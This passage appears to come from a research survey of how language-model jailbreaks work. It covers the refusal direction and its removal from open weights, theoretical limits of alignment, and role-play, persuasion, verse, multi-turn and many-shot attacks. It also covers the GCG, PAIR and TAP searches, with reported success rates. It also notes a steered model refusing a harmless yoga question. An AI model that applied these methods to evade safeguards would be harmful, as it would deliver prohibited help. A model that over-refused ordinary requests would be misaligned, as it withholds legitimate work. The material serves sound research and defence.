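*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also qualifies the word "shallow": it found that a model's internal activations reflect the harmfulness of a reply well past the first tokens, even when the model's next words are not a refusal. Its experiments inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply and read the activations there. A simple classifier could use these activations to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and more easily the further the reply had gone.

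### The refusal direction

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes when predicting the next token. At each layer and token position, they form a vector of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal.

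They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after the instruction, where the model is about to start its reply. At a given layer and position, let $x(t)$ be the activation vector for instruction *t*. The candidate direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}x(t)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t\in N}x(t)$$

Here *H* is the set of harmful instructions and *N* the set of harmless ones. Averaging largely cancels features specific to individual instructions and leaves those that distinguish the two sets. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate. The team kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions while changing the model little in other ways.

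Finding a difference does not show that it causes anything, so they intervened in two ways. To remove the direction they scaled *r* to length one, written $\hat r$, and subtracted from every activation whatever part of it lay along $\hat r$:

$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

In two dimensions, with $\hat r=(1,0)$, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). To add the direction, they added *r* to the activations at one layer.

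The researchers tested the refusal direction in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, and removing the direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

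Anyone who holds a model's weights can permanently remove this direction. Doing so hardly reduced general ability, and the largest model in each family scored within 1.4 points of the original on a broad knowledge test. The altered Llama 2 7B fulfilled 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt but 22.6% with it, whereas Qwen 7B stayed above 70% either way. The content of the system prompts did not fully explain this contrast, so something other than this one direction also seems to keep Llama 2 from complying.

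#### What later work corrected

Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal, because they had derived it from harmful and harmless instructions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two corrections from 2025. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal just after it, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction remains. Wollschläger and colleagues found that a model has cones of infinitely many directions, all of which can control refusal.

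*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was vague. Yet steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features shared by all the categories, with further features for each category that shape how the refusal is worded.

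A single direction does not capture everything in the network that affects refusal, but the original method still finds a direction that is useful for controlling it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, this time comparing refused prompts with answered ones, and used the resulting direction to measure refusal.

### A theoretical limit

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether any amount of safety training could be enough, and proved that under certain assumptions it could not. They treat a model's distribution over text, *P*, as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

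$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight α can be tiny but must be greater than zero. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and the bad component's average score must be at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. The two components must also be distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence generated by $P_-$ must, on average, have a log-probability at least β higher under $P_-$ than under $P_+$.

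The argument is then a matter of updating on evidence. After a prompt *s*, the log-odds that the text comes from the bad component are

$$\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The first term is very negative in a well-trained model. But if *s* consists of sentences typical of $P_-$, each adds about β or more to the second term, and enough of them make the total positive. From there on, the model continues largely as the bad component would. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, with a length in sentences of

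$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

If α is one in a billion, ε is 0.01 and β is 5, a prompt of six sentences is enough. These values of α and β are within the range that the team estimated for Llama models. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only one to two sentences, because the prompt length depends on the logarithm of α. An attacker who only resampled the unprompted model would need about a billion tries, on average, to draw from the bad component once. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, a protective system prompt lengthens the required attack prompt in proportion to the system prompt's length, so it delays the attack but doesn't prevent it.

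Wolf and colleagues tried the construction on Llama 2 13B Chat, with "agreeableness" as the behaviour. Since nobody can separate a real model into two components, they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as $P_-$. About three sentences sampled from the copy were enough to make the original disagreeable, as their estimates of α and β implied.

The theorem limits how long an attack prompt needs to be, but gives little information about how hard it is to find one. The proof finds the prompt by sampling from $P_-$, so the attacker must already have a model that misbehaves in the desired way. The result also covers only the model itself, so a safety filter could still block the prompt or the reply. A disagreeable manner is also much easier to induce by example than a correct technical explanation.

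The theorem also assumes that the bad component stays bad however long the text becomes, which may not hold. If a model had at least an even chance of returning to a refusal after every harmful sentence, no matter how many came before, it would contain no fixed component that misbehaves nearly all the time. The theorem could not then guarantee a prompt that makes the model do so. Qi and colleagues' recovery training pushes a model toward this behavior, though their tests stop at 40 tokens.

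### Testing the explanations against each other

The idea that safety training is shallow explains why a model that has started to answer a request carries on, but not why it starts to answer one written in Base64. Mismatched generalisation explains why it starts. Both ideas are relevant to Wei and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 fulfilled 9% of requests when only the request was in Base64 and 34% when the reply was too. The researchers took the difference as a sign that the model's own half-written reply normally helps to trigger a refusal.

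A prefilling attack can use a request in plain English of the kind that refusal training covers well, so unfamiliar input does not explain why it works. Competing objectives partly explains it, since pretraining favours a continuation consistent with the prefilled text, but the prompt contains no instruction for the model to obey. Qi and colleagues' measurements explain the attack directly and also cover fine-tuning, which the two failure modes do little to explain.

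Suffixes found by automated search are often gibberish, but an experiment on Qwen 1.8B by Arditi and colleagues suggests that mismatched generalisation to unfamiliar text does not fully explain why they work. The researchers appended either an effective suffix or a random gibberish one of the same length to 128 harmful instructions. The activations still pointed strongly along the refusal direction with the random suffix, but resembled those for harmless requests with the effective one. The effective suffix also drew the attention of the parts of the network that contribute most to the refusal direction away from the instruction and towards itself. The experiment tested only one suffix on one small model. Suffixes also do not seem to depend only on the opening words of the response, because recovery training nearly eliminated prefilling's success on Qi and colleagues' requests but only halved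 GCG's.

Arditi and colleagues point out that earlier work found a model's representation of harmfulness almost unchanged by adversarial suffixes, whereas they saw the suffixes suppress the refusal direction. Both findings can be true if harmfulness and refusal are separate directions. In such cases the network still represents the request as harmful and the failure comes later, which fits competing objectives better than a failure to recognise an unfamiliar request as harmful. But the refusal direction describes where refusal happens in the network, and does not predict which wording will suppress it.

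Role play and persuasion use ordinary language, and competing objectives is the most natural explanation for why they work. They are also common. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, by Zhou, Sun and Meng, sorts 43 published attack methods by the main weakness they exploit. Twenty rely on patterns of human behaviour that models learn in training, such as playing a part or deferring to authority. Nine use unfamiliar forms of input, nine manipulate how the reply begins, and five draw attention away from the harmful part of the prompt. These figures count published methods and don't measure how often each weakness leads to a successful attack. Many methods also exploit several weaknesses at once, and Zhou and colleagues know of no principled way to determine how much each one contributes to a success.

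## Attacks that reword or reframe the request

Anyone who can type into a chat window can reword a request or put it in a different setting. The custard question, for example, could become a line in a play, a plea from a relative, a sonnet, or the last in a series of harmless questions. These attacks take few resources and need no access to the model's weights. But Xu and colleagues observe that hand-designed prompts tend to reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. Chu and colleagues found that attacks based on rules of thumb could have high success rates but that defences easily weakened them.

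### Role play and fiction

A role-play prompt asks the model to answer the request as a particular character. A fictional prompt puts the request inside a story or a simulated world. This creates competing objectives, because the model can then refuse only by breaking off the scene. The fiction also makes it less clear whether the developer's rules apply.

The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected often combined such a setting with other strategies, including "privilege escalation", or telling the model it is in a special mode with fewer restrictions. The team tried the prompts on six models, with questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. In 2023, five of the prompts reached a 95% success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

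The models might have answered some of these questions without a jailbreak prompt. Across the six models, success rates were highest for political lobbying (85.5%) and legal opinions (79.4%), and many questions in these areas are harmless. Dolly, an early open model, had an average success rate of 85.7% without any jailbreak prompt.

OpenAI's November 2023 update weakened most of these prompts, but small changes in wording made the best ones more effective again. The update had therefore probably targeted known prompts rather than role play in general. Writing a new prompt doesn't necessarily take an expert. *Don't Listen To Me*, a 2024 study, examined how 92 people with varied backgrounds wrote such prompts and used the results to build a prototype that writes them automatically.

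Some newer attacks ask the model to analyse a story instead of taking part in it. For *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 cyberpunk stories that contained prohibited material. They asked models to analyse the plots using categories that the folklorist Vladimir Propp devised for Russian folktales. A thorough analysis would have to explain the prohibited material, and the model could treat that explanation as literary interpretation.

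The team tested 26 models from nine providers, using one prompt per story. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and people settled disputed cases. The attack success rate was 71.3% overall, ranging from 47.5% for Anthropic's models to about 91% for Meta's and Qwen's. It was higher for manipulation (95%) than for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (51.5%), perhaps because developers train models more intensively to refuse questions about weapons.

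These rates don't measure how much an attacker would learn, because the stories already contained some of the prohibited material and the judges checked whether a reply included harmful instructions, not how much it added to the story. The refusals are also hard to interpret, because models that refused rarely pointed out the hidden content. They may have been cautious about the task in general without recognising what the attacker wanted.

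### Persuasion

A persuasive prompt can state the request plainly and add a social reason to fulfil it. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini in *Call Me A Jerk*. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team, had previously described these principles in people.

For each principle, the team wrote one prompt that used it and a similar control prompt that did not. In the authority prompt, for instance, the user claimed that a famous AI developer had said the model would help. In the control prompt, the same assurance came from someone who knew nothing about AI. Each prompt asked the model either to insult the user, a harmless request that it usually declined, or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

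A larger study by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (May 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, so the models worked through the request before answering. The team asked each model how to make six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of the three models, six substances, seven persuasion principles and two prompt types, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

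A language model graded each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table compares the results for each principle with those for the insult in the first study.

| Principle | Insult, GPT-4o mini: control | Insult, GPT-4o mini: persuasive | Substances, three newer models: control | Substances, three newer models: persuasive |
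|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

Persuasion raised compliance for every principle on each of the three newer models, and 19 of these 21 increases were statistically significant. The average increase was smaller than in the first study, but the first study used a different model and one of its requests was only for an insult, so the smaller increase does not show that reasoning protects a model.

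In the published example, the control prompt for commitment is the question with nothing added. The newer models complied with this control 47% of the time. Only the persuasive prompts for commitment, social proof and scarcity had higher rates, so an attacker would probably have done better to ask the plain question than to use authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. The prompts for those four did better than their own controls, but both the prompts and their controls put the question in a scenario or added other remarks, which may have made the models more cautious.

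The team deliberately chose substances for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the experiment also does not measure how often persuasion overcomes firm refusals. Persuasion may have much less effect on a request that a model refuses every time.

A principle's effect can depend on the model and the request. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one request about a steroid 6% of the time when it came from a woman who was a stranger and 66% of the time when it came from "your sister". That 60-point increase is nearly three times the average increase for unity. Liking had one of the smallest effects, and a model sometimes identified the tactic in its reasoning: "The user is trying to butter me up."

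Meincke and colleagues do not know exactly why persuasion works. Their most plausible explanation is that models learn from human text in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and that human raters then reward polite, cooperative replies. This would make persuasion another case of competing objectives, since the habits that make a model pleasant would also make it easier to persuade.

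### Languages, ciphers and code

Translating the custard question into a language with little online text, or putting it into a cipher, keeps its meaning but changes nearly every token. This attack relies on the simplest form of mismatched generalisation. Another version draws a word using keyboard characters.

Xu and colleagues classify such attacks as exploiting flaws in particular models. The attacks they list need no feedback from the target model and allow fewer than ten variants of a request, so they are simple to use, but developers have few versions to train against.

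Encoding requests in Base64 worked on just over a third of them at best in Wei and colleagues' tests. Translating requests into rare languages almost never worked in Nguyen and colleagues' tests when a language model judged the replies. Such attacks fail on models that cannot read the unusual form and on models that have learned to refuse requests written in it.

An attacker can use code to change the task as well as the wording. For example, asking for a program that outputs a custard recipe makes the recipe part of a programming exercise. Xu and colleagues group CodeAttacker with role play and persuasion because all three make the prohibited output look like part of a legitimate task.

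### Verse

A poem can replace the usual vocabulary of a harmful request with metaphor while still using ordinary words in a known language, so the model has nothing to decode. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested such poems on 25 models from nine providers in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025).

The researchers wrote 20 poems in English or Italian, each containing a request about weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation or loss of human control over AI. To check whether the effect depended on their skill, they also had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, into verse, using five of the handwritten poems as examples of style. Each model received each prompt once, with the provider's default safety settings, and three language models judged the replies by majority vote. The last column of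 the table averages the rates for each provider's models.

| Provider | Plain requests | Converted poems | Handwritten poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% | 87% |
| Google | 9% | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% | 75% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% | 70% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% | 30% |
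| All 25 models | 8% | 43% | 62% |

The best comparison is between the plain requests and the converted poems, because they ask for the same things. The handwritten poems contained different requests, so the difference between their 62% and the converted poems' 43% does not show how much more effective human-written poems are. There were also only 20 handwritten poems, so each one changes a model's rate by five percentage points.

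The results varied too much between models for the attack to be called "universal". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe reply to all 20 handwritten poems, but GPT-5 nano gave none. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe replies slightly less often to the converted poems (0.6%) than to the plain requests (2.3%). The provider generally mattered more than model size or whether the weights were public, which suggests that differences in safety training were important.

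Smaller models often resisted better than larger ones from the same provider. The handwritten poems had a success rate of 10% against GPT-5, 5% against GPT-5 mini and 0% against GPT-5 nano. A small model may fail to work out the request behind a metaphor, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to read Base64. But the pattern is not consistent, since the poems had a success rate of 65% against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and 50% against the larger gpt-oss-120b.

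The judging could have made the rates too high or too low. Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies, and their labels agreed strongly with the automated verdicts. Bisconti and colleagues call the published rates a likely lower bound because their criteria were conservative. However, they also note that language-model judges tend to label too many replies as harmful, and they counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even without usable instructions.

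#### Why verse works

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, looked for the feature that makes a poem effective as an attack. They used the open model Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe replies to 10.4% of about 1,200 prose requests and 46.9% of the same requests in verse. Using 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, they then removed individual poetic devices from the poems or added them to the prose.

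No single device explained the effect. Removing rhyme changed 5 of 30 successful attacks into refusals, and adding rhyme to prose changed 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe replies. To make the lines rhyme, however, the team had replaced words that typically trigger refusals, and this substitution, not the rhyme, caused the seven changes. When they deliberately moved the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems, the results changed consistently. Swapping in fairly neutral words did not have this effect.

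The team also examined the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. A simple classifier could use the attention patterns to distinguish poems from prose almost perfectly, but it was much less accurate at predicting which poems, or which prose requests, would get an unsafe reply. So the model's unsafe replies were not caused by a failure to recognise poems. Its refusals seem to have depended partly on familiar words, and the attack became more effective as the text gained more unusual features. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose requests, which may have contributed to the attack's success.

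#### Other literary styles

If vocabulary and style matter more than rhyme or metre, other kinds of writing should work as attacks too. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate requests in five styles, including bureaucratic jargon, archaic theology and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Each prompt also included an instruction to interpret the text, combining unfamiliar wording with a competing task.

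Across 31 models, the plain requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones 55.14%. The theological style was the most effective, at 64.68%, and the memoir was the least, at 36.83%. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate on the rewritten requests, 16.73%, but this was well above their 5% on converted poems. The two benchmarks used different sets of models, and the newer prompts added an interpretive task, so the higher rate does not show that these styles are more effective than verse.

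The Indian Express reported in 2026 that the researchers had used poetic language on 31 systems, but the original poetry study tested 25. The figure of 31 may come from this later benchmark by the same research group, which tested that number.

### Requests spread over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker starts with a harmless message and approaches the prohibited request gradually. Someone who wanted the custard recipe could start with the history of French desserts, ask for more about one the assistant mentioned, and then ask about the sauce. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) called this method Crescendo and reported high success rates on systems that included ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 3 70B.

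Each message refers to the model's previous reply, so the attacker can let the model introduce the sensitive words. A question that would look suspicious alone becomes a natural follow-up, and the model's earlier answers make another answer more likely. The commitment prompts in the 2026 Wharton study had this effect in only two steps, with compliance with the main request rising from 47% to 83% when a model had already answered an easier, related question.

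Researchers often automate Crescendo. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes a version in which one language model writes the messages and another scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets the attacker's goal. The attack succeeds if the score passes 0.8 within eight turns. The attacker can also backtrack up to twice after a refusal, removing the failed exchange and continuing from an earlier point, because a refusal left in the conversation would make further refusals more likely.

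ActorBreaker, another multi-turn method from 2024, first asks about people or things connected with the prohibited subject and then moves towards the subject itself. Xu and colleagues rate both methods as highly diverse, with more than 100 possible variants for a single request. Training a model to recognise one such conversation therefore covers only a small part of what an attacker could try.

#### Why single-turn training leaves a gap

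If refusal training consists mostly of single harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, the model learns to refuse when one message reveals the prohibited aim. In a Crescendo conversation, the aim may become clear only from the messages taken together, and by then the context also contains several helpful replies. Training on single requests does little to teach the model to start refusing at that point.

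*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a model protected by circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. Earlier work had found that this defence reduced the average success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8%. In the 2025 tests, automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, as judged by a language model.

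The two rates are not directly comparable, because Crescendo had more chances to succeed. Each attack could use up to ten turns and ten backtracks. If a single-turn attack worked 3.8% of the time and each attempt were independent, 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.038)^{20}\approx 54\%$$

The close match is a coincidence, because Crescendo's early turns do not ask for prohibited output and its later turns depend on earlier ones. But it shows that extra attempts alone could produce a gap of this size. The judge was also sometimes wrong about whether an attack had succeeded, so the researchers carried out five attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

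Crescendo depends on the model's access to earlier messages. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) points out that models with a short context, or with no access to the conversation's history, are more resistant to it. Limiting a chatbot's memory this way makes it less useful, because users expect it to remember what they have just said.

### Many-shot prompting

In many-shot prompting, the attacker writes one long prompt with many examples of an assistant answering questions it should refuse, and puts the real request at the end. The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. This ability lets a model translate words into French after seeing a few pairs of English and French words, and in this attack the pattern it picks up is that the assistant always answers.

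Anil and colleagues, who described the attack in 2024, found that its effect follows a power law. They measured the negative log-likelihood of a prohibited reply *y*, which gets smaller as the reply becomes more probable. In its simplest form, the relationship for *n* examples is

$$-\log p(y\mid n)\approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the type of request. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same relationship in Llama 3.1 8B.

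Suppose that α is 0.5 and the negative log-likelihood is 8 with 16 examples. The reply then has a probability of $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. Every fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the negative log-likelihood, so the probability rises to about 2% with 64 examples and 14% with 256. These values are invented, but they illustrate how an attack that almost never works with a few examples can become a serious threat when the context window has room for hundreds. Researchers can also fit the curve to results from short prompts to estimate how well longer ones would work.

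*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) argues, much as Wolf and colleagues did for long adversarial prompts, that each harmful example adds evidence for a harmful mode of the model. If every example contributed the same amount, the model would change from almost always safe to almost always harmful over a fairly small range of *n*, whereas the power law describes a more gradual change. Overlap between examples could account for some of the difference, because after one exchange about custard, a second provides less new evidence than one about meringue would. The paper includes a term for this redundancy and predicts that a more varied set of harmful examples will have a stronger effect. Its account may not carry over fully to text-only prompts, because it deals with models that process images as well as text.

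Adding examples does not always help the attacker. *PANDAS* (2025) tested newer open models with about eight billion parameters and found no consistent rise in success as the number of examples increased. One possible reason is that models of this size make poorer use of long contexts than larger ones. Another is that some developers had trained their models to resist many-shot attacks. If that training used prompts with a particular number of examples, a model could resist prompts of that length but remain more vulnerable to shorter or longer ones.

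## Attacks found by automated search

An attacker can have a program try many prompts and keep the ones that work, instead of thinking up a new setting or style. This makes jailbreaking an optimisation problem, in which the program searches for the prompt that scores highest on some measure of progress towards the prohibited output.

Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about $10^{90}$ different strings, which is too many to try, so the search needs some signal to guide it. An attacker with the model's weights can use gradients. An attacker with only a chat window can have a second model read the replies and suggest improvements. An attacker can also keep trying random variants and check only whether each one succeeds.

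### Gradients

The best-known gradient method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix to add to an otherwise unchanged request. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).

The search needs a number to minimise. The probability of one complete prohibited answer would be too narrow, and the suffix would suit only that question. Zou and colleagues instead used the probability of an agreeing opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to make custard". If the opening consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_H$, the loss for a suffix *s* added to a request *q* is

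$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(y_i\mid q,s,y_{<i})$$

An opening with a probability of one in a million has a loss of about 13.8, and one with a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.7. The method relies on the model continuing with an answer once it has agreed, which fits Qi and colleagues' later finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. The opening repeats the request to keep the search on the subject, since a suffix meaning "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make "Sure" more likely but wouldn't lead the model to answer the request.

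Each round of the search starts by computing the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix. The gradient is used to estimate how much the loss would change if the current token were replaced by each other token in the vocabulary. In the main experiments the suffix had 20 tokens, and the program listed the 256 most promising replacements for each, or 5,120 swaps. The estimates are unreliable because a gradient describes very small changes and a swap is a large one, so the program picked 512 of the swaps at random, ran the model to get the exact loss for each, and kept the best. Over 500 rounds, this took 256,000 evaluations.

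An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way as GCG but chooses one position before it looks for replacements, whereas GCG compares swaps across all positions. This made GCG much more successful on Llama 2 7B Chat. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests at once and tried it on 100 new ones. GCG's suffix succeeded on 84% of them and AutoPrompt's on 35%. The shared GCG suffix also did better than separate GCG suffixes for individual requests, which succeeded 56% of the time. On Vicuna 7B, which had weaker safety training, both methods succeeded on nearly all requests.

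#### Transfer to closed models

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on several open models together, then used them to attack commercial models whose weights they did not have. The table gives the 2023 success rates on 388 requests. In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
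| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix, from Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM-2 results are based on eight replies per prompt, while those for the GPT and Claude models are based on one. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output. Transfer got worse if the search ran too long. The loss on the open models kept falling, but the suffix became too specific to them.

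*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows the GCG paper in judging an attack's success by keyword matching. Its list of about thirty phrases includes "I'm sorry", but also "Hello!" and "illegal", so a full answer that called something illegal could count as a failed attack.

Later measurements of GCG's success rate differ widely. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) lists 54% on Llama 2 7B for AdvBench requests. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports 2% on the same model for JailbreakBench requests, with Llama Guard as the judge. Both searches had a budget of 256,000 evaluations.

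#### Why the suffixes lost their force

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. A fluency check uses a language model to compute the perplexity of a prompt *x* with *n* tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity and random strings have high perplexity. Chao and colleagues set a filter to block any prompt with higher perplexity than every plain request in their test set. With the filter on, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3% on Vicuna 13B and from 57% to 1% on GPT-3.5. They had developed the suffixes without the filter, so the test does not show how GCG would do if its search also rewarded low perplexity.

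The suffixes are also fragile. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes several copies of the prompt, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 5%.

GCG suffixes transferred poorly to newer models, even without a filter. Mehrotra and colleagues tested 50 suffixes that worked on Vicuna 13B, and none worked on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. They suggest that developers had updated their models against GCG, and that meaningless strings are less likely to affect different models in the same way. Results for GPT-3.5 didn't fit the trend. Four of the 50 suffixes worked on the June 2023 version, while 57% of GCG's prompts worked on the November version in Chao and colleagues' tests. The two studies also used different requests and judges, so the newer version was not necessarily weaker.

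### Replies

Chao and colleagues replaced the gradient with a second language model. In their method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model receives the request and instructions to get a target model to fulfil it. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, comments on what to improve, and writes a new version. The target sees only the newest prompt each time, so PAIR searches for one good message, whereas Crescendo uses the earlier conversation as part of the attack.

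PAIR ran 30 searches for each request, with at most three prompts in each, for a limit of 90 queries. Some searches instructed the attacker model to use role play, and others to use logical argument or appeals to authority. In a test on 100 JailbreakBench requests, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests for Vicuna 13B, 73% for Gemini Pro, 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for GPT-4. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries for Vicuna and between 23 and 33 for the other three. PAIR rarely succeeded on Llama 2 (4%) or Claude Instant 1.2 (3%), and never on Claude 2.1.

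These rates may be too low. On 100 replies that people had labelled, Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks and counted 7% of the failures as jailbreaks. The team chose it because it rarely made the second kind of error and because other researchers could run it. When Llama Guard missed a success, PAIR kept searching and could still succeed, but it needed more queries.

Most of PAIR's successes came from the first or second prompt in a search. Further revisions helped less and less, and in very long searches the attacker started repeating itself. Much of PAIR's strength may therefore come from making thirty fresh starts, with refinement helping less. The type of start also mattered. With Vicuna as the target, role play alone found 82 jailbreaks, while the three approaches together found 88. As the attacker, GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69% of requests, while Vicuna, which is much smaller and less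 heavily safety-trained, succeeded on 78%. Chao and colleagues think safety training made GPT-3.5 less useful for writing attacks, and that it was also harder to make GPT-3.5 follow the required output format.

#### Branching and pruning

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), by Mehrotra and colleagues, extends PAIR by exploring several rewrites of each prompt and dropping the weak ones. In each round, the attacker writes four new versions of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model removes versions that have drifted from the original request, and the target answers the rest. The evaluator then scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round. The search ends when a reply scores 10 or after ten rounds.

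*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, a standard method that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step. If $\mathcal{P}^{(t)}$ is the set of on-topic prompts in a round, *r* their scores and *W* the number to keep, the next set is

$$S_{t+1}=\text{TopK}_W\big(\mathcal{P}^{(t)};r\big)$$

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 AdvBench requests. Both methods used Vicuna 13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator and judge.

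| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR on every model and usually needed fewer queries, but it sent Claude 3 Opus more than twice as many queries as PAIR did. PAIR also seems to have been limited to 60 queries, since it averaged exactly 60 on Llama 2 and never succeeded. The comparison on Claude therefore does not show which method would do better with the same query limit.

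Removing parts of TAP lowered its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo. When the attacker wrote one new version at a time instead of four, the rate fell from 84% to 48%. Without the check for off-topic prompts, it fell to 72% and the number of queries more than doubled. Success can fall without this check, even though the search discards less, because TAP keeps only ten prompts each round and off-topic ones that happen to get high scores can displace all the useful ones.

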